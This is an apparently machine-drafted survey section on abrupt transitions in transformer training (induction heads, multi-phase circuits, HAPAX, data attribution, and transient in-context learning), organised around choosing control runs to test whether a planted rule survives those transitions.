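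Starting weights also affect which induction circuit forms. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can build the circuit from any two of its layers, and Musat and colleagues found that small changes in two starting values could switch which two it used. Two circuits that share a part can also reinforce each other, so the one with the largest starting weights is not always the one that forms. In a before-and-after experiment, two seeds can therefore reach the same accuracy through different heads, and a planted property stored in one of those heads might survive in one run but not in the other.

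### Transitions with several stages

Some tasks produce more than one abrupt change in a single run. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence had its own probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the context. If there are two possible tokens, 1 and 2, and 1 has been followed by 2 three times out of four, the best estimate of the probability that 2 will follow 1 again is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 67%. A *statistical induction head* makes this kind of estimate by combining all earlier occurrences of the current token.

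The networks began by giving every token the same probability. They soon learned to predict whichever tokens were most frequent in the sequence, regardless of order. After a long plateau, they abruptly began basing their predictions on the current token. A one-layer transformer never made this last change. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that token frequencies didn't help, the two-layer networks learned the full solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. Relying on token frequencies therefore seems to have delayed the full solution.

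People also use in-context learning for more than copying. Given "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →", a language model should answer "Tokyo", which appears nowhere in the context. It has to infer the task from the examples and then recall a fact. *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used a small version of this problem. Three tasks labeled the same 64 classes differently. The network saw four examples from one task and then had to label a new item.

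Accuracy rose in three steps:

- At 30–40%, the network ignored the examples and answered from its weights. With three tasks to choose from, this was right about a third of the time.
- At about 75%, it also used the labels in the context, but not which item each label belonged to.
- At 100%, it combined each item with its label in the first layer, much as a previous-token head does, and used the complete pairs to infer the task.

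Labels alone can help by ruling out answers. Suppose the queried item has label 5 in one of two tasks and label 9 in the other, and no two items share a label within a task. If 5 appears in the context beside a different item, the answer must be 9.

This task suits a planted property that is stored in the weights, such as the "stop" rule. The network relies entirely on its weights at first, then relies more on the context after each of two separate steps, so a researcher could test whether either step weakens the rule. The final solution still needs stored associations, which makes it closer than pure copying to how language models are used in practice.

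With several attention heads, however, different heads specialized at the same time, and the steps in accuracy became much less distinct. Measures of the individual circuits still changed abruptly, so a researcher using a larger network would have to use those measures, instead of the accuracy curve, to decide when to take the "before" and "after" measurements.

### Can one part change abruptly by itself?

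The product model attributes the sudden drop to interaction between parts. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, found that the previous-token step can also appear abruptly by itself. They trained a single attention layer to output, at each position, the token from the position before. (They call the result a copy head, but it does the job of the previous-token head, not the final copying step.)

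Their theory predicts the most probable attention pattern, given the training data and the range of weights the network could have. With little data, that pattern spreads attention over the whole context. Another pattern concentrates attention on the previous token, and the patterns between these two are less probable than either. In their example, the concentrated pattern becomes the more probable of the two at around 300 training sequences, and the prediction jumps to it. Networks they trained in the usual way showed a matching drop in loss.

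The jump depends on the *softmax*, the function that turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. With *linear attention*, which omits the softmax, the network first learned to spread its attention evenly and then gradually shifted it towards the previous token.

This does not contradict the product model, because Lavie and colleagues compare networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas Singh and colleagues follow one network through training. But it does mean that interaction among the three subcircuits may not be the only cause of sudden change.

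### Options for a control run

These experiments offer several ways to block or shift the transition:

| Change to the run | Effect on the transition | What else differs from the host run |
|---|---|---|
| Use one attention layer | None occurred on Markov chains (Edelman and colleagues) | Depth and final ability |
| Keep only one second-layer head active | Later, with near-perfect final accuracy (Singh and colleagues) | Number of working heads |
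| Add classes or labels | Later (Singh and colleagues) | Training data |
| Add pairs to the context | Later, by roughly the square of the number of pairs (Muşat and colleagues) | Training data and input length |
| Make token frequencies uninformative | Earlier, with a shorter plateau (Edelman and colleagues) | Training data |
| Clamp part of the circuit to its ideal result | Usually earlier, and smooth if only one subcircuit is left to learn (Singh and colleagues) | The network never learns the clamped part |
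| Replace softmax with linear attention | Gradual, in a one-layer copying task (Lavie and colleagues) | How attention works |

A control run that keeps only one second-layer head is probably the closest match to the host run. The data, depth and training settings stay the same, and the network eventually gains the same ability. The delay is modest, so the researcher would have only a short period when the host run has changed and the control run has not. The length of the delay depends on which head is kept, so it would be worth trying each one first.

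Researchers could also use clamping to delay the transition for as long as they like. Fixing second-layer attention to spread evenly over the context would prevent the match from forming, without changing the data or the number of layers, so the network should stay on the plateau. The network would also have to learn the planted property under this restriction, so researchers should first confirm that it can.

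## Induction heads in language-model pretraining

Induction heads also form when language models train on ordinary text, without anyone designing the data to produce them. This is a large advantage over modular arithmetic for a before-and-after experiment. However, many other things change as the heads form, and researchers have disagreed about what the heads contribute.

### A bump in the loss curve

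Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Their in-context learning score is the average gap between a model's losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The gap was under 0.15 before the transition and stayed near 0.4 from then until the end of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model gave the 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th. The final gap was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The score therefore shows whether a model has been through the transition, but it is a poor measure of how capable the model is.

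The transition also produced a small bump in the training loss, where the loss briefly fell faster than just before or after. Individual skills such as arithmetic usually make up far too little of the training text to have a visible effect on the loss.

Some predictions got worse after the transition. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and models that had gone through the transition gave "Dursley" a higher probability at that point too. The same copying could affect tests of a planted property such as the "stop" rule. If the warning symbol appeared earlier in the input and was followed by something other than "stop", an induction head would favour repeating the violation. A researcher should therefore score inputs with an earlier violation separately from those where the warning appears only once. Otherwise, the rule could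 seem to have weakened when the model is copying a bad example.

In the small models, the transition came at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than in the large ones. The learning rate rose for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so its increase partly overlapped with the transition. Host and control runs should follow the same learning-rate schedule.

### Moving the transition

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make them easier to form. In ordinary attention, each position has a *key*, a vector that later positions use to decide how much to attend to it. Their "smeared key" design mixes each key with the one before it:

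new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. When s is low, the key at each position mostly represents the token before it. A previous-token head would otherwise have to supply this information, so an induction head can then work with a single layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models never do. In two-layer models, smeared keys made the transition happen earlier. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, point out that this is evidence about how models develop during training. Deleting a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it.

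Smeared keys could also give a before-and-after experiment a well-matched control. The experiment would use a one-layer model with smeared keys, and the control would be the same model without them, trained on the same data. The two would differ by only one parameter per head. But the control would never gain the ability, so it could not show what happens when a model gains it by another route.

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 tests in which they switched off an attention head and measured the effect. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. They had no such tests for their full-scale models, and they rated their evidence accordingly:

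| Claim | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Their main worry was that the model might learn at this point to combine information across layers, and that induction heads might be just one of several abilities that result. The smeared-key result counts against this explanation for one-layer models, which can't combine information across layers. In large models, other kinds of heads could still form in the same window and account for much of the improvement.

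*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* gives two reasons why the transition in which induction heads form matters for safety. First, abilities can appear abruptly, so undesired or dangerous behaviour could too, leaving researchers and society less time to prepare. Second, in-context learning lets a model's behaviour change during use, after training and testing are over. It might even involve *mesa-optimization*, a hypothesized situation in which a model develops its own optimization process. The paper reports no evidence of this, and in small models the simpler copying mechanism explained most of the in-context learning measured.

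### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

"In-context learning" can mean that a model's loss falls as it gets further into a long text, as in the score above. It can also mean *few-shot learning*, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Much of the dispute about induction heads comes from treating the two as the same thing.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads* in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country". To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and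 measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

Switching off function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy, especially in larger models. Switching off induction heads also reduced it somewhat, but mostly because of heads that scored highly as both types. When the researchers left the top function-vector heads on, switching off induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally. But induction heads mattered more for the loss-based score in models above 345 million parameters.

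*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that some heads that strongly affected few-shot tasks attended to the example answers much as an induction head would, but failed the standard induction-head test on repeated random tokens.

Induction heads might still be a necessary step towards few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. They suggested testing the idea by suppressing induction heads during training.

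In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, the loss excluded any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context. These were the tokens an induction head could predict, and they made up 31.7% of the total. They call this method HAPAX.

The HAPAX model did not go through the usual abrupt transition. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. Yet it was about as good at tasks whose answers have to come from the model's own knowledge, such as naming capitals or translating words. It averaged 19.5% over 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, HAPAX scored higher, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models began to improve on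 this stricter test at about the same time, and function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model.

This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not need the abrupt transition. Induction heads may still play a role, because the HAPAX model had some, though they were fewer and weaker. A stricter version that also left out near-repetitions cut copying accuracy by 89%. This version did worse overall on the ordinary few-shot test, but when the answer was absent from the examples, it beat the normal model on most of the tasks where the two clearly differed.

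Şahin and colleagues also found that the loss-based score mostly tracks copying. It rose suddenly in the normal model, but not when they calculated it only from tokens the model could not have copied. Researchers who use this transition as a proxy for a capability gain should therefore describe the gain only as an ability to reuse sequences from the context.

### HAPAX as a control run

HAPAX is close to the control run that a before-and-after experiment needs. It uses the same text, architecture and number of training steps as the host run, but lacks the transition. The model also keeps much of its few-shot ability, so a difference in the planted property between the two runs would point towards copying in particular.

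One drawback is that HAPAX actively discourages copying. When a token recurs, the token after it counts towards the loss only if it differs from the one that followed last time. An induction head would predict the wrong token wherever it had a match and the loss still counted. The HAPAX model did become worse at continuing repeated natural text as training went on. A planted property might survive because the transition never happened, or change because the model learned to avoid repetition.

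The method could also interfere directly with the planted property. If the warning symbol and "stop" appeared together twice in one context, HAPAX would omit the second "stop" from the loss. The researcher would have to exempt the rule from this and train on it equally in both runs.

HAPAX also gives the model fewer tokens to learn from. To check whether this explained the result, Şahin and colleagues did a third run of 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. That model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A before-and-after experiment could include a run like this as a second control.

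### The training text behind the transition

An abrupt change might suggest that the model has just met some unusually important text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such text in the training data of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more:

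influence of sample z = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the loss on the sample, and f measures how strongly a chosen head promotes the token it should copy. ∇ is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the head's weights change. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, which affects how far the weights would move.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive. Many were LaTeX or XML, and some were gibberish. The researchers retrained the models without these samples, removing at most about 10% of those they had analysed, and induction heads formed later. Adding extra copies made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding random samples had little effect.

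But in the 14-million-parameter model, the influential samples were spread evenly over the 1,000 steps analysed, which covered the period when the head formed, rather than concentrated at the transition. Samples from early, middle and late in this period all worked when moved into the same 100 steps. Induction heads continued to develop even when the model was not trained on 95% of the samples. The researchers concluded that the model builds up to the transition steadily, and that repetitive text makes it happen sooner. This fits the product model from the synthetic tasks, in which steady training produces a sudden drop in the loss once all the parts have developed enough.

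The in-context learning score changed with the induction heads in these experiments. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. But they used the loss-based score, so their result agrees with the HAPAX experiment if the ability it measures is mainly copying.

Changing the data in this way moves the transition with little other disruption, which suits a before-and-after experiment. Runs with and without the influential samples ended up with similar induction heads, and adding the samples had no visible effect on general language modelling or factual recall, so a host run and an accelerated run should differ mainly in timing. In the 160-million-parameter model, however, some induction heads weakened while others grew stronger, so a planted property that relied on one of them might be affected even if the model's overall copying ability was not.

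Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) report in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation using batch size (the number of sequences per training step) and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. A researcher could use it to decide where to place checkpoints, but it would be wise to leave a margin because Chen and colleagues place the formation period within the first 800 steps for their largest model and between steps 1,000 and 2,000 for their smallest.

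### Later changes in the same heads

The ability to copy persists after the transition, but the heads responsible for it can change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three public language models through training. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile text dataset, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on another, DCLM. OLMoE uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time.

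| Model | Earliest public checkpoint | At least three strong induction heads by | Half of all heads are attention sinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million tokens | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens |

An *attention sink* is a head that puts much of its attention on the first token, regardless of the text. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were attention sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens, while in the other two models it rose gradually. A researcher who took the "after" measurement from a late OLMo checkpoint could easily attribute damage from this second transition to induction heads.

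The set of induction heads also changed during training. In each model, only about a third of the heads that passed Xu's test either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training passed at both points. In OLMo, the overlap was low because new heads joined. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also stopped behaving like induction heads. Each circuit has only a few heads, so a single head can change the overlap a lot.

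The old heads that became attention sinks no longer contributed to copying. Two in OLMoE instead began attending to earlier copies of the current token, and switching off one of these still reduced copying accuracy by about 3 percentage points. That was a large share of the remaining accuracy, since the finished models got only 4% to 5% of the test sequences right.

A planted property could therefore fail long after induction heads form, because a head that supports it changes function. Researchers should measure the property soon after the transition and again much later, and check both times which heads it depends on.

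### What public checkpoints allow

Public checkpoints let a researcher date changes in a realistic model without paying to train one, but the dates are less precise than the table above may suggest. Xu's main comparison has no Pythia checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and a separate test found a strong induction head at about 2 billion. OLMo had two of its final three induction heads by 10 billion tokens. OLMoE already had its circuit at its first public checkpoint, so the circuit could have formed at any time before that. The difference in formation time between the two collections of text may be much smaller than the gap between 6 billion tokens and 20 billion or more. The models also differ in other ways, including the number of tokens they process per step.

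Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden, or two separate changes look like one. In Xu's comparison, Pythia's induction heads and first attention sinks both appear between the checkpoints at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues found the public Pythia checkpoints too far apart for their purposes, so they retrained the four smallest models from scratch and saved them more often. Şahin and colleagues saved their models every 100 steps, or about every 0.2 billion tokens, and have released checkpoints from the project. These could help researchers compare how a naturally learned behaviour develops with and without the transition.

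Closely spaced checkpoints might also reveal early warnings. Xu measured how many different directions a head's output uses across many inputs. For the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, before the head showed any sign of induction. This number also rises for other kinds of specialized heads, so it would not show which ability was coming. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all such warning signs were found in training runs whose outcome was already known.

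No public checkpoint contains the researcher's planted property, so the researcher would have to resume training from a checkpoint before the transition, add the property, and save new checkpoints along the way. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is too late for this, and OLMo's may be. Pythia 1B has a checkpoint at step 512, after about 1.1 billion tokens, when the head that will become its strongest induction head is still far from passing Xu's test. A model this early in training has learned little beyond which tokens are common and which tend to appear together, so the planted property would have to be about as simple as the "stop" rule.

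## In-context learning that appears and then fades

Grokking and induction-head formation each give a network a new ability. In transient in-context learning (transient ICL), the network keeps solving its training task about equally well but changes how it gets the answers. An experimenter can therefore test whether a change of strategy alone can damage a planted property.

The drawback is that ICL fades gradually. It emerges quickly, but its decline can last for tens of millions of training steps, so the fading is only loosely a host transition for before-and-after experiments.

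### Training past the peak

Chan trained networks for 500,000 steps on bursty sequences, in which the queried item also appears in the context. Singh and colleagues (2023) continued the same kind of training for up to 50 million steps.

Each sequence had eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture whose label the network had to give. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and three showed one other character, so the network could not succeed by repeating the most frequent label. There were 1,600 characters with 20 pictures of each, and every character kept the same label throughout training, so either ICL or in-weights learning (IWL) would work. The network was a 12-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream, trained without regularization by default.

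Accuracy on the ICL test, which uses randomly assigned labels, was still rising at 500,000 steps. It later peaked and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the IWL test slowly rose. The network was right on all its training sequences, and the training loss kept falling. There are more than 10²⁷ possible sequences, so the network almost never saw the same one twice, and a test on new sequences of the same kind would not have revealed that ICL was disappearing either.

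Two later papers support this result. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same early rise and gradual decline over 40 million steps, averaged over four seeds. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a slow decline on a different task, in which each context contains 30 examples from five classes.

Singh and colleagues also varied the network and the data:

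| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as steep |
| Wider residual stream | Higher | Slower |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More pictures of each character (10 to 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| Moderately skewed character frequencies | Much later | Slower |
| Extremely skewed character frequencies | ICL never emerges | None |

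The skewed data followed a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the character at rank x is proportional to x^−α. With the moderate skew (α = 1), the most common character appears ten times as often as the tenth most common. With the extreme skew (α = 2), it appears 100 times as often, and the network can do well by memorizing a few labels.

Adding characters probably slows the decline because the network sees each one less often and takes longer to memorize its label. To separate this effect from that of having more pictures, the researchers held the total at 256,000 pictures. 12,800 characters with 20 pictures each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 each.

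The effect of width is some evidence that in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) compete for space in the residual stream. When the researchers trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped IWL but not ICL. Wider networks therefore probably keep ICL longer because the two strategies interfere less, not because width improves ICL itself. A wide network might preserve a planted property for the same reason.

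In the replication by Kapl and colleagues, a four-layer network kept more of its in-context learning than a 12-layer one. This finding is less secure, since it rests on two seeds per setting.

### The opposite of grokking

*L2 regularization* adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Like weight decay, it favours solutions with small weights. When Singh and colleagues (2023) added a moderate penalty, ICL did not fade during their training runs. IWL instead rose slightly and then declined.

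Regularization also drives grokking, and it favours the same kind of solution in both cases. In modular addition, the general solution needs smaller weights but comes second, so regularization pushes the network to change. In the character task, the general solution comes first, which is why Singh and colleagues call transient ICL the opposite of grokking. ICL also appears to need smaller weights than IWL, so regularization keeps the network using ICL. The weights are presumably smaller because one matching procedure serves every character, while memorization needs a separate association for each.

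Singh and colleagues suspect that the softmax in attention leads a network to give up in-context learning even when it already gets every training sequence right. Softmax never puts all of a head's attention on the matching picture, so the wrong label always has some influence on the answer. Suppose in-context learning gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and a memorized association gives it 0.999. Accuracy is 100% either way, but the loss is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so training continues to favour memorization.

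The penalty's effect depends on its strength and placement. With a coefficient above 0.0001, ICL faded again and IWL never developed. Penalizing the attention layers alone did not prevent the fading, but penalizing the MLP blocks or the layers that process the pictures reduced it. This fits earlier evidence that networks store associations mainly in MLP blocks.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found almost the reverse in a smaller network, with one attention layer followed by an MLP. There, ICL faded only when they regularized the attention layer more heavily than the MLP. In their simplified model, the loss after ICL has emerged is approximately

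L = c·e^(−w) + ½λw²

Here w is the strength of the in-context answer, λ is the penalty on w, and c measures how much the MLP still has to memorize. The loss is lowest when w·e^w = c/λ. If λ is zero, w never falls. With λ at 0.001, the best value of w falls from about 5.2 when c is 1 to 1.7 when c is 0.01 and 0.09 when c is 0.0001. ICL fades as the MLP memorizes more labels because the penalty on strong in-context answers comes to outweigh their benefit.

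In both results, penalizing attention alone does not protect ICL, and the outcome depends on which strategy the penalty burdens more. In networks with no penalty, however, Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade, while Nguyen and Reddy did not. Nguyen and Reddy say only that the effects of one overall penalty on different circuits are hard to separate in a more complex model.

In either case, L2 regularization is a poor control for the "stop" rule from the earlier example, because it prevents the fading but also weakens associations in the weights, including that rule.

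### Four tests for telling strategies apart

Singh and colleagues (2025) reproduced the rise and fall of ICL in a network small enough to analyze in detail, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks. Each sequence had two labelled character images and a query, as in the five-token induction task, but each character kept the same label throughout training. The researchers rotated and flipped the characters to make 12,800 classes. ICL had largely faded after about 20 million sequences, or 625,000 steps, so the experiment takes far less compute than the original.

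The network could be using ICL, pure IWL, or context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), a hybrid that chooses among the labels in the context using the query-label associations stored in the weights. All three strategies give the right answer on training sequences, so the researchers built four tests on which their answers differ.

Suppose that training always paired character X with 23, Y with 24, A with 5 and B with 9. The query is X every time:

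| Test | Context | Answer scored as correct | ICL outputs | CIWL outputs | Pure IWL outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Training) | X 23, Y 24 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| ICL | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 0 | A guess, 0 or 1 | 23 |
| IWL | A 5, B 9 | 23 | A guess, 5 or 9 | A guess, 5 or 9 | 23 |
| CIWL | A 23, B 9 | 23 | A guess, 23 or 9 | 23 | 23 |
| Flip | X 24, Y 23 | 24 | 24 | 23 | 23 |

In the CIWL test, the correct label is in the context but beside the wrong character. ICL cannot use it because X is absent from the context. In the Flip test, the two characters have swapped labels, so the context and the weights give conflicting answers. A score of 100% on this test means the network always follows the context, and 0% means it always follows its weights. For every test except IWL, the researchers compared only the two labels in the context, so guessing scores 50%.

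Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, the network scored above chance on both the ICL and CIWL tests, so it could use either strategy. Its Flip score fell during this period because it increasingly used CIWL when the two conflicted. An ability can therefore lose its influence on behaviour well before it disappears.

A similar test in the 2023 experiments detected the fading of ICL earlier than the ordinary ICL test did. In a short run with 12,800 characters, ordinary ICL accuracy did not decline, but accuracy on swapped labels was already falling. With 1,600 characters, accuracy on swapped labels never reached 50%, so the model usually answered with the stored labels even when ICL was strongest.

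By the end of training, the two-layer network scored 98.7% on the CIWL test and close to zero on the IWL test. In a run 16 times as long, its IWL accuracy was 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels. The strategy that replaced ICL was thus almost entirely CIWL. That makes sense because the context always contains the correct label during training, and choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among 12,800.

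Results in the small set-up are somewhat sensitive to the details of the network and the data. ICL emerged only with learned position embeddings, not with two other common ways of encoding position. With 1,600 characters instead of 12,800, ICL appeared but never dominated. In one variant with MLP blocks and five pictures per character, ICL faded and then came back.

### Which layer changes

ICL and CIWL share most of their parts, although they look like rival circuits. In both, second-layer heads attend from the query to one of the two labels and copy it to the output. The circuits differ in the information that first-layer heads have placed at each label's position.

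While in-context learning dominates, the first-layer heads act as *previous-token heads*, which lets the second layer match the query against the picture beside each label. Later, the same heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues (2025) think that these heads convert each label into something like a typical picture of its character. The second layer could then match the query against this stored association instead of a picture in the context. They could not confirm this directly, partly because the representations of the 12,800 labels seem to be spread across the heads and to overlap.

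The researchers located the change with two weight-swapping tests. First, they replaced each checkpoint's second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. For checkpoints after the initial plateau, this made little difference. Where the original network used ICL, the combined network did too, even though its second layer came from a network that used CIWL.

They then did the reverse, keeping the first layer and the input embedding from one checkpoint and taking the rest of the network from later ones. The combined network behaved like the original network at the first layer's checkpoint, no matter how late the second layer's checkpoint was. The strategy therefore depends on the first layer, and the second-layer induction heads stay in place throughout.

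Deleting the first layer's direct connection to the output lowered CIWL accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.5%. But accuracy fell to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, which determine where that layer's heads attend, and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to the information those heads copy.

The same swaps would work on a planted property. If the "stop" rule had weakened by the end of training, a researcher could restore the early version of the first layer and see whether the rule recovered. If it did, the switch in the first layer would be the likely cause. If not, the damage would probably lie in the second layer. Because that layer hardly changes during the switch, slow forgetting would then be a better explanation.

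### Why a temporary strategy appears at all

The network learns ICL first, even though training eventually favours CIWL, in large part because the two strategies share a second layer. Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, which only ICL can solve, and it got stuck on a long plateau. It learned ICL quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary run and held them fixed. ICL therefore emerges more easily when the network could also solve the task another way.

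However, the borrowed second layer came from a network that had once used ICL, so it might have kept some trace of ICL. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data that only CIWL can solve and borrowed its second layer at different ages. ICL formed with second layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences, but not with younger or older ones. A partly formed CIWL circuit seems to provide what ICL requires, while a finished one is too specialized.

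ICL also has to emerge before CIWL is complete. Late checkpoints from the CIWL-only run never developed ICL when switched to ordinary training data. This may explain why networks trained on few characters often don't develop ICL, since they can memorize the labels too quickly.

The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition *coopetition*, and they summarize it in a toy model that extends the earlier product model. With single numbers in place of vectors again, let b and c stand for the matching and copying parts that both strategies share. Let a stand for attention to the previous token, which only ICL uses, and d for attention to the label itself, which only CIWL uses. The loss is

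L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

The first bracket is the ICL loss plus an offset μ, and the second is the CIWL loss. Because they are multiplied, solving the task either way makes the total small. The offset means that even perfect ICL leaves some loss for CIWL to remove. The last term penalizes having a and d at once, and α sets how strong this competition is. With μ and α both at 0.1, as in the paper, the loss is:

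| State of the network | a | b and c | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| ICL only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| ICL, with CIWL half formed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

ICL comes first because in the full model a, b and c are vectors of 20 numbers, while d is a vector of 160 and takes longer to learn. ICL removes most of the loss, but d can lower it further. Once d has grown, the competition term pushes a down, and ICL fades.

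The researchers built the speed difference, the final preference and the competition into the model by hand, so its reproduction of the fading is unsurprising. It is more impressive that the model also produces an effect they did not build in. In the simulation, CIWL briefly gets slightly worse just as ICL becomes strong. When the researchers looked again at the real network's loss on the CIWL test, they found a similar setback.

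### Data that makes in-context learning last

The toy model also suggests how to stop the fading. If μ is zero, perfect ICL leaves no loss for CIWL to remove, so whichever strategy is learned faster should remain permanently. In the character task, the offset plausibly arises because ICL has to match the query to a different picture of the same character, whereas CIWL matches it to a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues (2025) removed this disadvantage by placing the exact query picture in the context. They kept 20 pictures of each character, so memorizing the labels was as hard as before.

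With these *matched exemplars*, ICL emerged and stayed, and the Flip score settled near 100%. ICL also showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer network, although it had not completely faded in the ordinary run by then.

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, independently found that exact copies strengthen ICL and make it less transient, and that one copy of the query was enough. Copies also made previous-token heads form, probably because identical pictures are easy to match and the network can then learn the rest of the circuit. On three sets of photographs, ICL emerged only with copies. The copies left IWL largely unaffected, which is encouraging for a planted rule stored in the weights.

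Matched exemplars therefore provide a control run with the same architecture, labels and training settings as the host run. Both runs gain ICL, but only the control keeps it. The main difficulty is that the two runs may be at different stages after the same number of steps. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repetition within the context made ICL emerge about four times as fast on a related task. The "before" checkpoint in each run should therefore come at a similar Flip score, and both runs should then get the same amount of further training. The same paper warns that too much repetition can produce strategies that generalize badly. A network that has only matched identical pictures might fail on different pictures of the same character, so the tests should include some that differ.

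A second control blocks ICL from the start. To check whether CIWL depends on an earlier ICL phase, Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. ICL never appeared, and CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule as usual. This control uses the same data as the host run and ends with the same strategy, but it never switches from ICL to CIWL. If the "stop" rule weakened in the host run but held in the control, the earlier ICL phase would be the likely reason.

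Blocking particular heads is not enough to prevent ICL. The researchers identified the three first-layer heads responsible for ICL in one run, then retrained from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. ICL still emerged, only slightly later, which also suggests that its appearance is not due to chance features of the starting weights.

Architecture can slow the fading too. Kapl and colleagues tested a network that applies the same four layers three times, and another that starts with four layers and grows to 12 by copying some of them. Both kept more ICL than an ordinary 12-layer network but had lower IWL accuracy, so in a before-and-after experiment they would have much the same problem as L2 regularization.

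### Fading with words instead of pictures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from pictures of characters. As a step towards language, Singh and colleagues (2023) replaced the pictures with the vectors that LLaMA language models use for tokens, and grouped these vectors into 3,200 classes of five. ICL did not always emerge, but whenever it did, it later faded, and faster than with pictures. They suggest that nobody had noticed this fading in language models because natural text has many rare words and skewed frequencies, both of which delay it.

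Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, looked for fading in-context learning in models trained on real text. They used checkpoints from the MultiBERTs, a set of language models that learn by filling in missing words, and trained a small classifier to read a word's part of speech from a model's internal vectors. They then tested it on sentences of the form "The *noun* is *adjective*" with random vectors in place of both words, so that only the sentence structure showed which was the noun. Accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. They call this ability *structural* in-context learning, and they saw it fade in Pythia-1.4B as well.

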